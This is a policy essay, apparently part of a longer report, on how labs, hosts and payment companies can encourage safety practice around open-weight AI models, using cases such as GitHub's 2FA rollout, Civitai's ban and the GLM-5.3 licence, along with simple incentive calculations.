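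GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports that nearly 95% of the contributors who received the 2FA requirement in 2023 complied, and that adoption among all active contributors rose by 54%. If the share of active contributors using 2FA was still about 16.5% when the programme began, a 54% rise would bring it to only about 25%, because GitHub had not yet applied the rule to most users.

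Requests for help with two-factor login fell by a third at GitHub, which had expected an increase. GitHub had redesigned the setup process beforehand and asked users to check their settings after 28 days. During that check, a quarter of users corrected a mistake or replaced a lost login method, which kept them from getting locked out.

This is much better evidence of changed behaviour than a count of licences or model cards. Adoption had been low for years, so most of these people probably would not have acted without the rule. GitHub also checks the second factor at login, so nobody can claim to comply without doing so. Moving to another site would take far more effort than setting up a phone for login. But the report doesn't include the number of account thefts the rule prevented, and attackers may have turned to other methods.

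Hosts can't enforce a ban on harmful models as easily as GitHub enforced two-factor login, because the people who want those models gain by hiding them. GitHub's users had no similar reason to evade two-factor login, since it protects their own accounts. But checking for exact copies of removed models is almost as easy. Wang and colleagues recommend that hosts share the hashes of models they remove, so that other hosts can block these copies automatically. This would have caught any of the 5,000 re-uploaded models whose files were unchanged, but it would not catch altered copies or new models of the same people.

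### Should payment companies decide what people can share?

Civitai complained that payment companies treated it as high risk even though its adult content was legal and moderated. Companies can normally choose their customers, but a few card networks handle most online payments, so a refusal can have the effect of a law without legislative approval or court review. Payment companies can also enforce their rules inconsistently. Stripe forbids sex work on its service, yet it handled payments for Mage, an image generator where 404 Media easily found fake sexual images of celebrities.

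Supporters of payment pressure can reply that the alternatives were failing the victims. Civitai had ignored many breaches of its own rules, and model developers were not suing anyone under their licences. A payment company can also act within days and affect users in many countries. However, Civitai's payment company gave only a few days' notice and then withdrew before that period ended. Lawmakers could keep the speed and reach of payment pressure and make the process fairer by requiring payment companies to publish their rules, give notice and hear appeals.

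Pressure from payment companies can also lead sites to remove harmless material. Two of the banned models that people re-uploaded to Hugging Face depicted Vladimir Putin, and someone might use those for satire. 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries* describes how Fansly effectively banned content featuring humanlike animal characters because payment companies classed some of it as simulated bestiality.

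This objection has a good answer in the case of models of real people. Civitai had already tried a narrower rule that allowed these models but banned sexual images, and it failed because nobody can limit what a downloaded model will generate. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, 299 of the 323 requests for real people contained nothing explicit, but a model made for any of them could still produce sexual images. This answer doesn't apply to Fansly's users, whose characters were not real people and could not be victims.

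A host could allow models of people who have consented, and Civitai says it is working on ways to verify consent. In four of the requests that Ghosh and colleagues found, the requesters claimed to want models of themselves or their spouses, and Civitai had no way to check. A reliable system would have to confirm that the person giving consent is the person in the photographs, and let them withdraw it later, though withdrawal would not delete copies that others had already downloaded.

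## Making access depend on safety practice

Civitai changed its rules because it needed a payment company's service. AI labs have similar leverage because open communities want their next models. A lab could give earlier or fuller access to hosts and developers who test models, document risks and remove abusive material, and refuse it to those who don't. This would give open communities a reason to adopt safety practices and labs less reason to fear publishing.

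The proposal rests on four premises:

- Labs withhold models partly because they fear misuse.
- Better practice in open communities reduces misuse.
- Labs can see who follows the practices.
- Labs can deny access to people who don't.

### Do labs withhold models because they fear misuse?

Z.AI's GLM-5.3 is the clearest recent case. On 14 August 2026, Z.AI announced that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.AI had deliberately trained the model to find flaws, but its skill at exploiting them grew more than the company intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on well-defended software, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Z.AI admits on the model card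 that these abilities developed faster than it expected, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

Z.AI's delay in publishing the GLM-5.3 weights is weaker evidence of caution than it looks, because Chinese developers typically wait 10 to 14 days before publishing weights, often for commercial reasons. Z.AI sold subscriptions and API access to the model during the delay. Meta also had mixed reasons for keeping Muse Wonder closed.

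Community practice can affect a lab's decision to release a model only by changing the expected cost of misuse. Suppose a release would gain a lab $10 million but lose it $7 million in sales and $5 million in expected misuse costs. The lab would keep the model closed. If better community practice halved the cost of misuse, the total loss would fall from $12 million to $9.5 million and the lab would publish. But if the lab expected to lose $20 million in sales, it would keep the model closed even if nobody misused it. The proposal can therefore lead to the release of models with modest commercial value, but probably not of a leading lab's best model.

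### Does better community practice reduce misuse?

Careful practice by most developers does more to prevent harm from carelessness than harm from deliberate misuse. Partnership on AI suggests that guarding against deliberate misuse may also require defences outside AI, such as stricter security at biological laboratories.

Z.AI was worried about hackers, who can download the weights and ignore the model cards that others publish. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the GLM-5.3 launch page and warned that open models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". If Brockman is right, careful behaviour by most of the community would do little to reduce the danger.

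But not every strong open model is that dangerous. In July, American and British government institutes tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The worst outcome in these tests is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target computer. K3 never achieved it, while the most capable closed models averaged 20 successes with their safeguards off. GLM-5.3 may still be that dangerous, since it scored well above K3 on the same benchmark in Z.AI's own tests. K3's result does suggest that labs could publish some strong models without giving hackers much help. For those models, more of the remaining risk comes from careless uses that community practice can prevent.

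### Ways to limit access

Labs have several ways to limit access, and they differ in how much control the lab keeps.

| Form | Who gets access | Can the lab see how people use the model? | Can the lab withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Selected partners first, the public later | Partly, in the early stages | Only until it publishes the weights |
| Download on application | Approved applicants | No | It can refuse the next model |
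| Registered access to a hosted model | Approved people or organisations | Yes | Yes |
| Certified inference providers | The public, through approved companies | Only if the companies report it | It can withdraw certification |
| Licence condition | Anyone who meets the condition | No | Only with a legal threat |

In a staged release, as Partnership on AI describes it, a lab starts with a small group of trusted partners, then admits more researchers and developers, and finally opens the model to the public. It reviews the results of each stage before starting the next. Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 was short and ended when the company published the weights in late August. After that, anyone could download the same file as its security partners, even if they had never tested anything. The only reward a staged release offers for good practice is therefore earlier access, and only if the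 lab chooses its partners for their good practice.

Developers can require people to identify themselves and explain their plans before downloading a model, and Hugging Face lets them collect this information through a form. Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program* is a demonstration that copies Z.AI's application form for security partners, with a person reviewing each request. Such a form may put off someone who doesn't want to give their name, but applicants can lie about their plans. Approval also doesn't prevent leaks. Meta's first LLaMA leaked even though Meta had approved the researchers who received it.

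Neither labs nor hosts appear to publish how many applicants they refuse, or whether they later check that successful applicants kept their promises. If almost everyone is accepted, applicants have little reason to change their practices. A lab could publish the number of applications, the reasons for refusals, and the number of people it barred from a later model because of how they used an earlier one. The last figure would be the most useful, since it would show that the lab had noticed bad practice and acted on it.

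OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Labs can offer outside researchers access to hosted models with the same requirement. Hosted access satisfies the last two premises of the proposal much better than a download does, but users never receive the weights, and labs can attach conditions more easily when they share less.

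Inference providers may be the best compromise. They are few and easy to identify, they can see how customers use a model, and they want a good relationship with the lab because they will want its next model. The Kimi K3 licence already gives them a commercial reason to seek Moonshot's certification. A lab could require certified providers to monitor for serious misuse and report incidents, without affecting people who run the model on their own machines.

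### The security review in the GLM-5.3 licence

Z.AI published GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence. The licence for GLM-5.3 follows the MIT text almost word for word, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, but adds one condition. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, quote it in full. A company must pass Z.AI's security review before using the model or its derivatives for any commercial purpose if:

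- the company or one of its affiliates runs a "Model as a Service" business, and
- the combined revenue of the company and its affiliates exceeds $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months.

A Model as a Service business gives outsiders access to inference or fine-tuning, with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. According to noze, the definition excludes companies that only build the model into specific features of a product for end users, or that only pass requests to a model someone else hosts.

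The largest cloud companies would therefore need a review. An inference provider with $50 million in revenue would not, and neither would a car maker with $100 billion in revenue, as long as no company in its group ran such a service. As with the Kimi K3 licence, a group that meets both criteria would also be restricted outside its cloud business.

Brand and Lambert point out that the English text doesn't define "affiliates". A start-up partly owned by a cloud company might not know whether it needs a review. The Chinese version uses a term that Chinese law defines, but that may not reassure a company elsewhere.

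This condition is unusual because the company has to pass a review rather than pay a fee. It has two problems as an incentive for better security. Z.AI can choose any reasonable scope and method for the review, so a company can't tell from the licence which practices would help it pass. The condition also exempts small providers, which may have weaker security than a cloud company with hundreds of specialists. However, a few reviews could cover services that reach a very large number of customers.

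A company that failed the review could still offer GLM-5.2 or the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which Z.AI released under the MIT licence. noze found that by 2 September people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the full GLM-5.3 94,403 times. This difference shows that many users are happy with the smaller model, but it doesn't show that the condition drove people away, because Flash is also much easier to run.

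Without published criteria and results, outsiders can't tell whether the review improves security or mainly gives Z.AI an advantage in business negotiations.

### When is future access worth more than breaking the rules?

A lab can't take back weights it has published, so its main threat is to withhold later models. Suppose a developer who fine-tunes models can save 100 units of time and money by skipping a safety practice. The lab excludes violators permanently if it catches them. Each later release is worth 30 units to the developer, who values every release at 0.8 times the one before because it is further in the future. Future access is then worth

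30 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = 30 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 120

If *p* is the chance that the lab catches and excludes the developer, skipping the practice has an expected loss of 120*p*. Compliance pays only if

120*p* > 100

so *p* must be above 0.83. That would be hard to achieve, because the lab can't see what people do with downloaded weights.

Exclusion also hurts less if the developer can get the model from someone else. Let *r* be the share of a release's value that a copy provides. Compliance then pays only if

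120*p*(1 − *r*) > 100

| Value of a copy, *r* | Loss from exclusion | Chance of exclusion needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | More than 83% |
| 10% | 108 | More than 93% |
| 50% | 60 | Compliance never pays |

Once a copy provides more than a sixth of the original's value, even certain exclusion is too weak an incentive. Copies of open models are often worth much more than that. Within days of GLM-5.3's release, other people had converted it into formats for different hardware. One set of conversions, from the company Unsloth, had 74,544 downloads by 2 September, according to noze. Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF* is a similar conversion of Meta's model. These copies are a normal and useful part of open development, but anyone the lab had barred could download them too. If a lab asked hosts to remove copies, users could upload them elsewhere, as they did after Civitai's ban.

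Another lab's model can also be a good substitute. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 tied on Artificial Analysis' index, which combines nine benchmarks, so a developer who lost access to one could often use the other. Labs could agree to exclude the same people, but competitors that jointly refuse to supply someone may violate competition law. Under such an agreement, a mistaken accusation at one lab would also shut an innocent developer out of all of them.

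Conditional access works better when developers lose little by following a practice. If skipping the practice saved only 20 units, and a copy were worth half as much as the original, the lab would need to catch just over a third of violators. A lab might persuade developers to fill in a proper model card, which took about 40 minutes in Liang and colleagues' experiment, but not to run expensive tests or accept a large loss of users.

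Early access has an advantage over later access because no public copy exists yet, unless someone leaks the weights. But a head start is worth less than the model itself. If two weeks of early access were worth a third of each release's value, the developer's future access would be worth 40 units, too little to justify a practice that costs 100 units. An inference provider might value the same two weeks much more, since it could win customers while interest in the model was highest. Labs would therefore do better to offer early access to providers than to everyone who fine-tunes models.

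### Why a threat to stop publishing doesn't work

A lab that can't identify violators might threaten to keep its next model closed to the whole community if misuse becomes too common. Suppose 10,000 developers each value future releases at 120 and would spend 100 to follow the safety practice. Each would gain 20 if they all complied and the lab kept publishing, but nothing if they all ignored the practice and the lab stopped.

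But one developer has almost no influence on the outcome. If complying reduced the chance of closure by one in 10,000, it would be worth

120 × 0.0001 = 0.012

to that developer, at a cost of 100. Every developer has the same reason to let others do the work, so few would comply. The threat would also punish people who had followed the rules, while someone who wanted to misuse the current model could keep using it.

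Developers may also doubt a lab's threat to stop publishing models. Nvidia publishes models to sell chips and would hurt its business by stopping. A lab that trails its rivals would lose the attention and outside help it gets from publishing. If other labs kept releasing similar models, the community would lose little.

A large host is different because its decisions affect many users at once. Suppose future releases from a lab are worth $1 million to a host, and better moderation would reduce the chance of losing them by 30 percentage points. Moderation would then be worth $300,000 to the host even without a direct reward. A private agreement with a few large hosts is therefore more promising than a public warning to thousands of developers.

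### Building safety into the release

A lab can also add safeguards to the model before it publishes the weights. It then doesn't need to identify careful users or exclude careless ones, because everyone who downloads the original model gets the safeguards automatically.

Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training to make the model itself harder to misuse, because people who download the weights may run it without any filters. The model card, which Lambert quotes, still recommends that developers add safeguards suited to their own product.

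The model card for *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a re-upload on Hugging Face of Meta's smaller open model, describes how this kind of training works. The model first learns from selected examples of safe behaviour, such as staying within its permissions when it uses other software. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system penalizes answers that break the safety policy and rewards helpful answers to legitimate requests. Without that reward, a model could score well by refusing everything.

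If Muse Spark Open is a version of Meta's older Muse Spark 1.2, as Lambert thinks, safety training lowered its score on Artificial Analysis' index by only one point, and a developer could add safeguards without losing many users. Some observers suspected that the training had damaged the model, because it performed worse than the newer Muse Spark 1.3. Meta reports that the model met the safety thresholds in its own framework, and it promised a full evaluation report. Because the weights are public, outsiders can also check these results.

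The main weakness is that later training can weaken or undo the safeguards, whether someone does this deliberately or while adapting the model for a harmless purpose. Partnership on AI recommends that developers work on safeguards that survive such changes. Safety training is therefore most useful when people run the model unchanged. Anyone who changes the model should test it again.

### Who is responsible for which practice?

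If a lab wants to reward good practice, it has to decide what to expect from each group. At their 2024 workshop, Partnership on AI and GitHub divided safety measures among the people who develop, adapt, host and build on open models. These are some of the main ones:

| Measure | Mainly responsible | Should support it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and filter training data | Original developers | Adapters |
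| Test for safety and misuse | Original developers | Adapters and app developers |
| Provide guidance and safety tools | Original developers | Adapters |
| Publish a licence that forbids harmful uses | Original developers | |
| Mark AI-generated content | Original developers and app developers | |
| Moderate models on a hosting site | Hosts | |
| Add safeguards for a particular use | Adapters and app developers | |

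Adapters are people who fine-tune a model or make it run on different hardware. Many of the measures are mainly the responsibility of the original developer, which usually has the most money and is the only one that can filter the data before the first training run. But the developer can't foresee every use. If a clinic adapts a general model to answer patients' questions, the clinic is better placed to test the medical answers.

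Partnership on AI shows how the measures fit together through the example of sexual images made without consent. The original developer can remove harmful images from the training data. The developer and anyone who adapts the model can add filters, hosts can remove models built to make such images, and app developers can detect abuse and let users report it. Social media sites can limit the spread of any images that are still made. If one group fails, the others can still prevent some of the harm.

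When groups share responsibility, each may assume another has done the work. A developer may expect adapters to retest a model, while the adapters rely on the developer's original results. Partnership on AI warns that poor documentation makes this worse. Its division of duties is also nonbinding and reflects only an initial consensus among workshop participants.

A lab could require groups that want early access to follow this division of responsibilities, asking adapters for new test results and hosts for records of how they handled reports of abuse. A company that does more than one of these jobs should meet the conditions for each. Partnership on AI notes that a hosting service that also runs models can monitor their use much as an app developer can, so a lab could reasonably expect more from it than from a site that only stores files.
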